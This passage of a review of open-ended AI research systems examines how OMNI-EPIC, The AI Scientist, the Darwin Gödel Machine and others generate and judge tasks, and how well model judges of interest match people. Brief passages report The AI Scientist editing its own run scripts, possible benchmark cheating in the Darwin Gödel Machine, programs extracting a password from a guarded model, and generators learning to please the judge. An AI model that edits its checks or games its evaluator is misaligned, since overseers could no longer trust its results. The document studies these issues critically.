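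Faldor and colleagues point out that the run produced moving platforms, buttons and levers although none of the three starting tasks had moving parts. But the models' prompts also contained examples of environment code, and the published examples include a boat that moves when the robot presses a button and a door that opens when the robot touches a lever. The researchers had therefore supplied some of these ideas, though Claude used them in many new settings.

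Several of the tasks also ignore what the robot can do. The restaurant task requires stacking dishes, the outdoor task requires lifting a ball too heavy to push all the way, and another task has the robot pick coloured cubes off a conveyor belt. The published prompt forbids all of these. The run included no training, so nothing could correct these mistakes. Each impossible task entered the archive as learned and could then serve as an example for the next proposal. The long run therefore gives a fair idea of how varied the proposals can be, but shows very little about how many of them an agent could learn.

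The runs with training are better evidence on that point, though they are much shorter. Faldor and colleagues did five and show one in detail. In that run, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and GPT-4o rejected 1 as uninteresting. A single rejection among 23 tasks could mean that Claude's proposals were good or that the check was easy to pass. That run also seems to have gone better than usual, since the median share of tasks learned across the five runs was 63.2%.

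The researchers then removed parts of the system one at a time to see which ones mattered. When they showed Claude randomly chosen tasks from the archive instead of similar ones, agents learned only 5 of the tasks it generated. When they showed it successes but no failures, agents learned 7, and Claude kept proposing tasks like those that agents had already failed. When they removed any mention of learnability from the prompt, agents learned none.

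Each of these results comes from a single run, which Faldor and colleagues compare with the displayed run. The large drops make sense, but they are little evidence of the size of each effect. The last comparison also changes more than one thing, because the new prompt drops the request for learnable tasks and adds a request for rich environments with many different objects and terrains. Such tasks would be harder to learn anyway, so the added request may have caused some of the failures.

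### Counting new tasks

A system that invents its own tasks can't be scored on a fixed test, so researchers need another way to judge its progress. Faldor and colleagues use one measure of variety and two counts of solved tasks.

Cell coverage measures how varied the tasks are. The researchers convert each task's description and code into a long list of numbers, reduce the lists to two dimensions and lay a grid over the result, usually 50 cells by 50. They then count the cells that contain at least one task. The grid resembles the one in MAP-Elites, but a statistical method finds the two directions in which the tasks differ most, so nobody has to choose dimensions such as height or weight.

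Coverage reveals repetition, since tasks with nearly the same description and code tend to fall into the same cell. But it shares a weakness with other formulas for novelty, because a new setting or different objects can move a task to a new cell even if the robot has to do much the same thing. For example, the building-site task sounds quite unlike a game of pushing blocks against a wall, but the code would accept nearly the same behaviour for both.

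ANNECS (Accumulated Number of Novel Environments Created and Solved), which members of the POET team introduced in 2020, counts the new environments that are neither too easy nor too hard for the agent when the system creates them and that the system eventually solves. Suppose an agent in Crafter learns to collect two pieces of wood, then three, then four, and then to make a pickaxe, and each task is moderately difficult when it comes up. ANNECS rises by 4, even though three of the four tasks are nearly the same.

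Faldor and colleagues therefore added a third condition, that a foundation model must judge the task interesting compared with those the system has already solved, and called the result ANNECS-OMNI. If the model accepts the first wood task and the pickaxe task but rejects the other two, ANNECS-OMNI rises by 2.

Faldor and colleagues compared OMNI-EPIC with two reduced versions. One had no archive, and the other, "Learning Progress Only", kept the request for learnable tasks but dropped the request for interesting ones and GPT-4o's check. They report that the full system covered significantly more cells than either in the long runs without training. But they ran each version only three times, which is too few to give strong evidence even if every run of the full system beat every run of the others. In the shorter runs with training, the full system tended to cover more cells, but the difference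 wasn't always significant.

The version without an archive is also a rather weak baseline. Faldor and colleagues set the randomness of the models' output to zero, so the same prompt gives nearly the same answer each time. Without an archive, the prompts would differ little, and Claude would probably keep proposing similar tasks. The comparison confirms that the proposer needs information about earlier tasks, but a stronger baseline would have replaced the archive with another source of variety.

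The counts of solved tasks come from five runs with training for each version. The full system scored significantly higher than both reduced versions on ANNECS and ANNECS-OMNI. Its ANNECS-OMNI score kept rising until the runs ended, which Faldor and colleagues call "a new high watermark" for the field. With so few tasks per run, a rising score can't show that the system would continue indefinitely.

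ANNECS-OMNI is also circular, because a foundation model grades the output of a system that foundation models steered. Claude had already generated tasks that were meant to be interesting, and GPT-4o had filtered out those it rated dull. For the full system, the counts with and without the final grading were identical, so the grader accepted every task that agents had solved. Faldor and colleagues take this as a sign that all these tasks were interesting, but we would expect the same result if the grader largely repeated GPT-4o's earlier check. The "Learning Progress Only" version had no such check, so the measure favours the full system from the start.

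Using Claude to propose tasks and GPT-4o to check them reduces the risk that a model will approve tasks because they reflect its own biases. But both models learned from large collections of human writing and may share some biases. If both overrate tasks that sound inventive, those tasks will pass the check and raise the score.

The full system's lead on plain ANNECS is stronger evidence, since that count doesn't depend on a judgment of whether tasks are interesting. The lead is also a little surprising, because a version that aims only for learnable tasks might be expected to solve more of them. That version may have proposed more near-repeats, which were too easy to count. Plain ANNECS still depends on the success tests, so an agent that drives into the zone without the cube could raise this count too.

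## Exploring research ideas and an agent's own code

The same loop can run on anything that a foundation model can write and a computer can test. The AI Scientist uses it to explore research ideas, Automated Capability Discovery to explore tests for language models, Foundation Model Self-Play to explore strategies for two-player games, and the Darwin Gödel Machine to explore changes to its own code.

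Some of these systems keep and build on results that a model rates as interesting compared with earlier ones. Others favour results that score well on a fixed test, and preserve some variety only so that the search doesn't get stuck. Researchers call both kinds open-ended, although a search for a higher test score has a fixed goal.

| System | What judges interest | What it stores | What checks the result |
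|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | The language model that proposes the ideas, with people choosing among the results in one trial | Ideas, with the model's own ratings | Experiments, then an automated reviewer |
| Automated Capability Discovery | The language model that writes the tests | Tests that another model passed or failed | Code, or a model acting as judge |
| Foundation Model Self-Play | A language model, except in a version that considers only the score | Game-playing programs for each side | Matches between the programs |
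| Darwin Gödel Machine | Nothing; it selects by test score and number of offspring | Every version that still works | Coding benchmarks |

### Research ideas

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) automated machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. A person supplies a short program that trains a small model, such as one that learns to write like Shakespeare. A language model then proposes an idea to study, plans the experiments, and rates the idea from 1 to 10 on each of interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The system adds the idea to an archive, which it shows to the model when asking for another.

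The system searches published papers and discards ideas too close to existing work. It then edits the program, runs up to five experiments, writes a paper and has a language model review it. It can change any of its experiment code, and *AI Finds A Way* shows cases where it changed its own run scripts.

The interest rating seems to have had little influence on which ideas the system pursued. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet studied diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. Of 51 ideas, it judged 49 to be novel and turned 38 into complete papers, for about $250 in total. Experiments failed for the other 11 novel ideas, and Lu and colleagues don't mention dropping any idea for being uninteresting. The automated reviewer gave the papers an average score of 3.82, while human reviewers give the average accepted paper at NeurIPS, a leading conference, about 6.

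Lu and colleagues also found that the model tends to overrate its ideas. One idea was a network with separate branches for overall shape and fine detail. The model gave it 9 for interestingness and 8 each for novelty and feasibility, but the automated reviewer scored the resulting paper 5 and rejected it. This doesn't prove that the interestingness score was wrong, since an interesting idea can lead to a poor paper. Lu and colleagues thought the idea was well motivated, but they found a coding error in the fine-detail branch. The paper also described one result as a "3.3% improvement" when the result had worsened by that amount. They suspect that the method worked for a different reason from the one given in the paper.

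In principle, the system can build on its own discoveries, because it adds each paper's review to the archive before generating the next idea. In the experiments, however, Lu and colleagues generated ideas without waiting for the reviews, so they could run more of the work in parallel. New ideas therefore built on untested proposals, as in OMNI-EPIC's long run without training. The average review score didn't fall as a result. This could mean that feedback from earlier papers adds little, or that the automated reviewer can't detect its benefits.

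### Checking the papers

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) describes a later version of The AI Scientist that doesn't need a starting program. To choose a novel topic, the system writes each idea as a short abstract and searches the literature for gaps. It then tries many variants of the experiment, and language models pick the most promising ones to develop, based on performance, how training progressed and the quality of the graphs.

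Yamada and colleagues use an automated reviewer to compare versions of the system, so its accuracy matters. They tested it on papers submitted to ICLR in 2025, after the reviewer's training data ended. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones, was 66%. Human reviewers also reached 66% in an earlier experiment, in which two committees judged the same NeurIPS papers. But the errors were of opposite kinds:

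| | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer | 52% of bad papers | 17% of good papers |
| Human reviewers | 17% of bad papers | 52% of good papers |

Here a paper counts as good if the conference, or the other committee, accepted it. Yamada and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't exact because the two sets of papers differ. Still, the difference between the reviewers matters for a system that can produce papers cheaply. If 10 out of 100 papers were good, then at these rates the automated reviewer would accept about 8 of the good papers and 47 of the others, while the human reviewers would accept about 5 and 15. About 15% of the papers the automated reviewer accepted would be good, compared with about 24% of those the human reviewers accepted.

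Yamada and colleagues also submitted three generated papers to an ICLR workshop on unexpected and negative results, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but Yamada and colleagues withdrew it, as planned from the start. The other two did not meet the standard for acceptance.

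The workshop was fairly easy to get into, accepting 70% of papers compared with 32% at the main conference. If each generated paper had a 70% chance of acceptance, one or none of the three would get in about 22% of the time. Three papers are therefore too few to tell whether the system does worse than the workshop's usual authors. Yamada and colleagues also reviewed the papers themselves and concluded that none was good enough for the main conference. They list weak ideas, faulty code and inaccurate citations among the system's common failings.

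People had also picked out the most promising outputs at each stage. Yamada and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same three papers without this filtering, along with many others and at a higher total cost. But someone would then have had to find the good papers among the rest, which is the job a model of interestingness is meant to do. The only outside judgement of the generated papers came from the workshop's reviewers. Such reviewers don't usually rerun experiments, so their scores reflect how convincing a paper is more than whether its results are correct.

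### Tests for another model

A system can also explore what an existing model is able to do. In Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, one language model, the scientist, writes tests for another, the subject. The same model can play both roles. The system repeats these steps:

1. Show the scientist a random sample of tests from the archive, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
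2. Ask it for a new family of tests, written as code, with instructions for the subject and a way to score the answers. The scientist sees how easily the subject solves them and adjusts the difficulty.
3. Retrieve the most similar tests in the archive and ask the scientist whether the new ones are "interestingly new". If not, discard them.
4. Run the tests on the subject several times and store them, recording a capability if it consistently succeeds and a failure if it consistently fails.

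This method selects tests by interest, since the archive keeps a new test whether the subject passes or fails it. The archive gives the scientist examples to build on, but unlike the robots in OMNI-EPIC, the subject doesn't learn from the tests.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 interestingly new families of tests, at about 10 cents each. Some results were surprising. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues, but when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it failed to replace "dog".

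People who examined the tests judged 92.2% of them clear and valid. Their verdicts on the subject's answers mostly agreed with the automated scores, with an F1 score of 0.86. (F1 combines the share of answers marked correct that were correct with the share of correct answers that were marked correct; 1 is perfect.) The automated scoring marked slightly too many answers correct, and agreement dropped on tests that people found very difficult. This limits what the system can reveal about a model's most advanced abilities.

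The number of tests is only limited evidence about the subject. When Lu and colleagues replaced the subject with Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, the number of new families rose only from 1,330 to 1,395. When they kept GPT-4o as the subject and made Claude 3.5 Sonnet the scientist, it rose to 2,873. Claude's tests covered more unusual topics, such as language design and musical composition. But the scientist also decides which tests are interestingly new, so Claude may have had more ideas, been less strict, or both.

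After 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o, the filter still accepted about 20% of new proposals. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the system had more to discover about the subject. It could also mean that a language model can always label another variation as interestingly new.

### Strategies for a game

Self-play trains a program by having it compete against itself or against other programs that are also improving. It has produced champion-level players, but they may all settle on similar ways of winning. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, have a language model write the players as code, which allows a bigger change of strategy from one version to the next. They compare three ways of choosing what to keep:

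- The score-only version keeps one program per side and asks the model to improve it after each match.
- The novelty-only version keeps an archive for each side. It asks the model for an interestingly new program, then asks whether the result really is new compared with the most similar programs in the archive. Scores don't affect which programs it keeps.
- The combined version also adds every program that the model judges to be new. If a program isn't new, it competes with the most similar one in the archive, and the better of the two stays.

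The combined version works like MAP-Elites, except that the language model decides whether two programs are different enough, so nobody has to choose the grid's dimensions. Interest therefore determines which programs compete for a place, and the one with the best score wins it.

Dharna and colleagues tested all three on Car Tag, a chase in which the pursuer is faster but can't turn sharply. A game lasts up to 1,000 steps. If the pursuer catches the evader after n steps, the evader scores n/1,000 and the pursuer scores 1 − n/1,000. GPT-4o wrote 250 programs for each side. Some simulated possible futures before each move, while others estimated where the opponent was heading.

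All three versions produced pursuers at least as good as the human-written ones used for comparison. The score-only and combined versions also produced evaders that matched the best human-written one. The novelty-only version, which chose by interest alone, produced variety but had trouble producing good evaders. The score-only version produced the strongest evader overall, so choosing by score alone was enough to find strong players in this game. But the differences between the best players weren't statistically significant, so the tournament can't rank the methods.

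The combined version did best on a measure of both variety and quality. Dharna and colleagues placed the programs on a grid of 625 cells according to how similar their code was, took the best score in each cell, and averaged over all cells, counting empty ones as zero. A method that fills 300 cells with an average score of 0.5 gets 0.24, while one that fills 150 cells with an average of 0.8 gets 0.19. This measure favours the combined version because it rewards what that version was designed to do.

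Dharna and colleagues also tried asking GPT-4o for new programs without showing it any match results. This too produced good pursuers, probably because GPT-4o's training data included many standard methods for this kind of chase. They therefore tried a less familiar text game, in which an attacking program must get a password out of a guarded language model. Without feedback, the attackers never beat the last three of the seven levels of defence. With feedback, all three versions beat the first six levels but not the seventh, which combines several of the earlier defences.

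The archives held programs that could beat each of those defences separately, but no single program could beat them all. To produce such a program, the system would have had to show the language model the right examples together, and the model would have had to combine them without breaking any. An archive can therefore contain all the stepping stones to a solution even if the system never reaches it.

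### A program that rewrites itself

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to a coding agent, a language model that edits and runs software. The system is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Because such proofs are infeasible in practice, the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead. It changes only the program around the language model, including the agent's tools and working methods, and not the model itself.

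The archive starts with a single simple agent. The system then repeats these steps 80 times, usually with several parents at once:

1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Show another language model the record of a coding task that the parent failed, and ask it for one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make this change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
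5. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The choice of parent depends on α, the share of test tasks an agent has solved, and n, the number of working offspring it already has. Agents with a perfect score are excluded. For the others, the system calculates:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5)))

h = 1 / (1 + n)

chance of selection = (s × h) / (sum of s × h over all eligible agents)

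The value of s rises with performance, most steeply around 50%, while h falls as an agent has more offspring. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Agent | Tasks solved (α) | Working offspring (n) | s | h | s × h | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 17% |
| B | 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 35% |
| C | 40% | 1 | 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.134 | 48% |

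Agent B solves the most tasks, but C is more likely to become a parent because it has fewer offspring. Even A, which is much weaker, has a one-in-six chance. Suppose the system picks C, which produces a working agent D that solves 45% of tasks. C now has two offspring and D has none. On the next draw, D has a 61% chance of selection, B 16%, C 15% and A 8%.

Zhang and colleagues call h a "novelty bonus", but it doesn't measure how different an agent is from the others. A near-copy with no offspring gets the full bonus, five times what an original design with four working offspring gets. The loop has no step for judging whether a change is interesting, so the Darwin Gödel Machine chooses by score and spreads its attempts across many agents to avoid dead ends.

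### Gains from the archive and from self-modification

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from GitHub, and on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The table compares the best agent found by the full system with the best agents from three reduced versions. The Polyglot figures come from a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
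|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-modification: the starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always builds on the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Much of the gain didn't depend on self-modification. When the starting agent made every change, the system still gained 19 of the 30 percentage points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. Self-modification may account for the rest, since an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving its own code.

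The version without an archive did badly, but it is a weak baseline because it always builds on the newest working agent, even if the latest change made that agent worse. The version that always builds on the best agent is a fairer comparison. It scored about 10 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench and 8 lower on Polyglot, which suggests that weaker agents were useful stepping stones. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent supports this, because it includes two agents that scored lower than their own parents.

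Chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues give no standard deviation for the reduced versions. A full run on SWE-bench also took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run without self-modification or without an archive cost about $10,000. With the same budget, the reduced versions could have tested more changes.

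The full system's scores are also somewhat inflated. It picks the best of many agents using the same tasks on which it reports their results, so some of the winning agent's lead will be luck. The best agent solved 38.0% of the sample of Polyglot tasks but 30.7% of the full set, which is still more than double the starting agent's 14.2%. The model that suggested improvements also saw the benchmark's hidden tests, which could have helped the agents cheat, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no answers written into the code.

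Many of the improvements were sensible engineering, such as viewing and replacing parts of a file instead of the whole file, or making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best. Changes like these should help on other tasks too, and some did. The best SWE-bench agent solved 28.9% of Polyglot, which had played no part in its development. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, while the starting agent solved 19.0%. But with two other language models, the best Polyglot agent beat the starting agent by only 1.2 and 1.3 points, so much of its gain may have depended on the model used during the search.

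### How open-ended these systems are in 2026

A benchmark limits how far the Darwin Gödel Machine can go. As agents approach a perfect score, the benchmark becomes less useful for deciding which changes to keep. The code could keep changing, but the selection rule can't distinguish interesting changes from pointless ones. For future work, Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the set of tasks evolve along with the agents, so that the search is no longer tied to one objective, and letting the agents change the selection rule.

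Automated Capability Discovery has no such limit, since the scientist can keep writing new tests, but its archive does not improve the subject. The AI Scientist comes closer to pursuing interesting ideas and learning from the results. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) lists its later version among the applications of open-ended methods. The paper adds that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely deployed, and places many current systems between static models and fully open-ended agents.

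*Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), a University of British Columbia news article, reports that The AI Scientist can so far do research only in computer science. In the article, Jeff Clune, one of the system's developers, describes a community of AI agents whose discoveries build on their own earlier ones, but he presents this as still needing more research.

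## Testing the judge of interest against people

Zhang and colleagues compared the judgments of OMNI's language model only with judgments they had written themselves. To find out whether a model's judgments of what is interesting match those of people in general, researchers have to have both judge the same tasks and measure how often they agree.

### How to measure agreement

The researcher first decides whose interest the model should match, then picks tasks like those the system will have to judge. Almost any judge would do well on easy choices, such as between making a first pickaxe and collecting a fourth piece of wood.

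People use rating scales differently, so one person's 60 may be another's 80. Asking them which of two tasks is more interesting avoids this problem. It also fixes the level of agreement expected by chance, because a model that guesses will agree with a person half the time if the order of each pair is random. When tasks are instead labeled "interesting" or "boring" one at a time, chance agreement depends on how often the person and the model use each label. If each independently calls 80% of tasks boring, they will still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the tasks.

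Several people should judge each pair, so that the researcher can measure how often two people agree before bringing in the model. Suppose that two people agree on 75% of pairs, and that the model agrees with a person on 68%. Dividing 68 by 75 gives 91%, which makes the model seem almost as good as a person. But a coin toss would get 50/75, or 67%, by the same calculation. Subtracting chance from both figures gives a fairer one:

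(68 − 50) / (75 − 50) = 18/25 = 72%

The model therefore achieves 72% of the agreement beyond chance that people have with one another.

A model can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each person independently picks the more popular answer with probability q. Two people agree when both pick the popular answer or both pick the other one, so q² + (1 − q)² = 0.75, which makes q about 0.85. A model that always picked the popular answer would therefore agree with a person 85% of the time. Its score would be higher because its answers lack individual variation, not because its judgments are better. On the same assumptions, the model in the example picks the popular answer about 75% of the time.

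Small studies can't distinguish 68% from 75%. With 100 comparisons of each kind, the seven-point gap has a standard error of about 6.4 points. A gap that size needs roughly 320 comparisons of each kind to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

### Ratings of mathematics problems

*A Matter of Interest* used a similar design, but with ratings instead of pairs. It recruited 63 people online, all with some college mathematics. Each rated ten of 18 problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty, after thinking about each problem for at least a minute. The problems came mostly from American school contests or were variations on contest problems. Twelve language models rated the same problems, most of them 20 times each.

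For each problem, the researchers averaged the people's ratings and each model's ratings. The models' averages accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in the people's averages, depending on the model. When the researchers randomly split the people into two groups, one group's averages accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's. The best models therefore predicted people's average ratings about as well as other people's ratings did.

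That is a good result for the models, with some reservations. The human figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 53% to 87%. The set also included a deliberately dull problem, "What is 28 + 13?", and any judge gets some credit for rating it low. Most importantly, averages don't show how much people differ. The researchers therefore calculated how far the ratings in one set would have to move, on average, to match the spread of another. Two groups of people were 9.5 points apart. The closest model, the small Mistral 7B, was 12.4 points from the people, while GPT-5 and o3, two much more capable OpenAI models, were more than 21 points away.

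The models' judgments of interest also seemed to depend too heavily on difficulty. For a typical person, difficulty accounted for a little under half of the variation in interest. For the reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, it accounted for at least 90%. A judge like that would add little to a system that already screens tasks for difficulty.

In a separate survey, 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad rated how much various qualities, such as a simple and elegant statement, matter to them. Their answers covered the whole scale from "not important" to "very important". Most models gave only one or two different answers per quality, even when the researchers asked 50 times.

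The least encouraging result came from problems written by models. Three models wrote 90 contest problems in total, the researchers removed the invalid ones, and 30 new participants rated a selection. People found many of these problems interesting, but the best model judge's ratings had a correlation of only 0.336 with theirs, which accounts for about 11% of the variation and isn't statistically significant. Models that agreed well with people on human-written problems did no better here than the others. People's average ratings ranged from about 44 to 83, so the low correlation can't be entirely due to the problems being similar in quality, which tends to lower correlations.

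This matters for systems such as OMNI-EPIC, in which a model writes almost all the tasks that the judge evaluates. A judge could pass a test on human-written tasks and still judge model-written ones poorly.

### Ratings of research ideas

People agree less about research ideas than about contest problems. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in language processing to write one idea each, and had a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write ideas on the same topics. Another model rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide their origin. Then 79 researchers, some of whom had also written ideas, scored them blind. On average, they rated the model's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

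Si and colleagues also measured how much the reviewers agreed with each other. They split the reviewers into two random halves, used one half's scores to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half sorted those ideas the same way. They then compared several model judges with the reviewers' average scores. Chance agreement is again 50%.

| Who or what judged | Agreement |
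|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 reviewers, on finished papers | 71.9% |
| NeurIPS 2021 reviewers, on finished papers | 66.0% |
| Expert reviewers, on ideas | 56.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, comparing pairs of ideas | 53.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scoring one idea at a time | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o, scoring one idea at a time | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o, comparing pairs of ideas | 45.0% |
| The AI Scientist's automated reviewer | 43.3% |

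The best model scored 53.3% and the experts 56.1%, where chance is 50%. The 2.8-point gap is weak evidence that the model judges well, because the experts themselves were only 6.1 points above chance. By the calculation used above, the model has (53.3 − 50) / (56.1 − 50), or 54%, of the experts' agreement beyond chance. The five model scores are all multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests a test on about 60 ideas. If so, the best model got 32 right, where guessing would get 30 on average.

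Si and colleagues had earlier rewritten conference submissions as proposals and shown them in pairs to the same Claude judge, which picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time. That success didn't carry over to the new ideas. Si and colleagues also warn that a model that matched human agreement might still be a bad judge. Several people's errors partly cancel out, whereas a model that relies on a misleading feature makes the same error every time.

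Expert scores are themselves a doubtful standard. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from the first study on a topic they knew. People had written 19 of the ideas and the model had written 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea. New reviewers then scored the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

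| Average score out of 10 | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for people's ideas on every measure. After someone had tried the ideas, the model's ranked below the people's, but with so few projects that difference isn't significant when each idea counts once. Scores before and after were only weakly related in most cases. The model ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to be somewhat less exciting once someone had tried them.

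A judge that perfectly matched experts' first impressions would therefore have preferred the model's ideas, and would probably have been wrong. Comparing a judge with people is a reasonable test of whether it reproduces their taste, but it is harder to test whether that taste identifies work worth doing, because someone has to do the work first.

### Familiarity and sameness

A language model learns from what people have written, so it may judge common subjects better than rare ones, or mistake familiar ideas for worthwhile ones. People also tend to write about what makes something interesting late. They could describe the vacuum tube as a step towards the computer only once computers existed, so old texts are a poor guide to which odd device will matter next.

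The evidence for this bias is indirect. People and models agreed much more on human-written contest problems than on model-written ones, and when *A Matter of Interest* converted the problems into lists of numbers, the two kinds formed separate clusters. Both results fit a judge that does best on familiar material, but they could have other explanations. A direct test would use pairs of tasks that people find equally interesting, with one task in each pair on a subject that people write about far more often. An unbiased judge would choose the task on the more common subject half the time.

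There is better evidence that models resemble one another. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, started from 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it, gave the titles and abstracts of those works to nine models from five families, and asked each model for a new idea. In a separate run, GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, sorted the human and model ideas by the kinds of gap they addressed and contribution they made. On a sample of 150 papers, its labels agreed closely with those of two of the researchers.

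Connecting separate lines of work was the main aim of only 12.1% of the human ideas, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% across the nine models. Combining or unifying existing methods was the main contribution in 5.1% of human ideas and in 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas. Even for the model closest to people, about 35% of its ideas would have to change category to match the human mix of gaps. People wrote more papers that explained or measured something or exposed a risk.

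The set-up probably exaggerates the difference. The prompt included an instruction to look for gaps across the supplied papers, which invites the models to propose connections. The human authors had no such instruction and knew far more than a handful of abstracts. But the prompt can't easily explain why models from different companies all favor connections, or why they favor them so strongly. Simple imitation of common writing doesn't explain it either, since such ideas are fairly rare in the human papers.

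A judge that looks at one idea at a time would miss this pattern, because each idea may be sensible even if the collection keeps repeating one approach. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas scored 2.60 out of 3 for identifying a precise obstacle, slightly above the human ideas at 2.56. As Faldor and colleagues describe, the second judge in OMNI-EPIC compares each new task with similar ones in the archive, so it can reject a near-copy. But it has no obvious way to detect that hundreds of tasks on different subjects follow the same approach.

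Repetition also limits what a system gains by generating more ideas. Si and colleagues had their model write 4,000 ideas on each topic, showed it the titles of its earlier ideas, and asked it not to repeat them. They counted two ideas as duplicates if their numerical representations were very similar, and only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct. The model dates from 2024 and the count depends on the similarity threshold, but the number of distinct ideas was levelling off well before the model reached 4,000.

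A second model may not provide an independent opinion about what is interesting. In *A Matter of Interest*, the OpenAI models' average ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with one another, and the correlation was 0.90 within both the Qwen and Mistral families. Combining models brought the spread of ratings closer to that of people. The best combination, three Mistral models and o3, was 9.1 points from the human ratings, about as close as two groups of people were to each other. The researchers found it by searching every possible combination, but the distance stayed about the same on problems they had kept out of the search. Adding more models tended to make the match worse. The combination of GPT-5 and o3 was 20.6 points from the human ratings.

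Zhang and colleagues expect OMNI to improve as foundation models improve. Better models may know more, but these studies give little reason to expect their taste to be closer to people's. Chen and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three series, and in each series the larger model's choice of gaps was further from the human pattern. In the mathematics study, the model whose ratings were spread most like people's was one of the weakest.

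### When a proposer learns to please the judge

The agreement studies test a judge on tasks that were not chosen to fool it. An open-ended system is a harder test because it keeps whatever the judge approves. Zhang and colleagues expect Goodhart's law to apply here. In their example, if a task generator is trained to produce tasks that the judge rates as interesting, the judge might stop being a good indicator of interest.

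Agreement with people on a random sample offers little protection against rare errors. Suppose a judge is right about 999 tasks in 1,000 but badly overrates the last one, perhaps because its description sounds grand. A test with 320 random pairs uses 640 tasks and has a better than even chance of including no such task, so the judge will probably pass. A generator rewarded for the judge's approval will eventually produce one of these overrated tasks, and training will then make grand-sounding tasks more and more common until they are most of what it produces.

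In an early experiment, *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) used language models to evolve short texts, such as stories about a spy and a politician. The method is a version of MAP-Elites in which one language model writes variations on texts from the archive and a second judges them. The researchers ask the second model whether a new text is good and on topic, and use the probability that it answers "yes" as the quality score. They also ask it what kind of text it is, such as a romance or a horror story, and use the answer to place the text on the archive's grid.

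The grid let the researchers use qualities that are hard to write as a formula, but they still had to name them. When they chose genre, for instance, any variation in the narrator was incidental.

Six people, all researchers on the project or their colleagues, then judged samples of the texts without knowing which method had produced them. Two people read each text, and they chose the same one of three categories 73% of the time, compared with about a third expected by chance. The model agreed with a reader equally often. The readers judged only qualities such as genre and mood, which is easier than judging whether a text is interesting.

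The model's quality scores matched people's ratings less closely. In general, texts that the model rated higher also got higher ratings from people, but this relationship disappeared at the very top, between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had found phrases that raised the model's scores without improving the text. The search ran for 2,000 rounds and only selected which texts to build on, without retraining the model that wrote them, so selection alone seems to have been enough to expose the flaw.

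The comparison with simpler methods also suggests that much of the improvement the model measured wasn't visible to readers. By the model's scores, the method clearly beat every alternative at filling the grid with good texts. But when people scored the texts, the method got 0.772 and repeatedly using one fixed prompt got 0.767. Each figure comes from a few small sets of texts, so people might have noticed a modest advantage in a larger study.

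Another version used a cruder judge, which scored texts by their numerical similarity to the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". Here the failure was more obvious, because the highest-scoring texts ended up closely resembling that phrase and people rated them poorly.

Bradley and colleagues suggest judging with several models, in the hope that they won't share the same blind spots. The choice of models would matter because correlations within model families are high.

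### Adding human feedback

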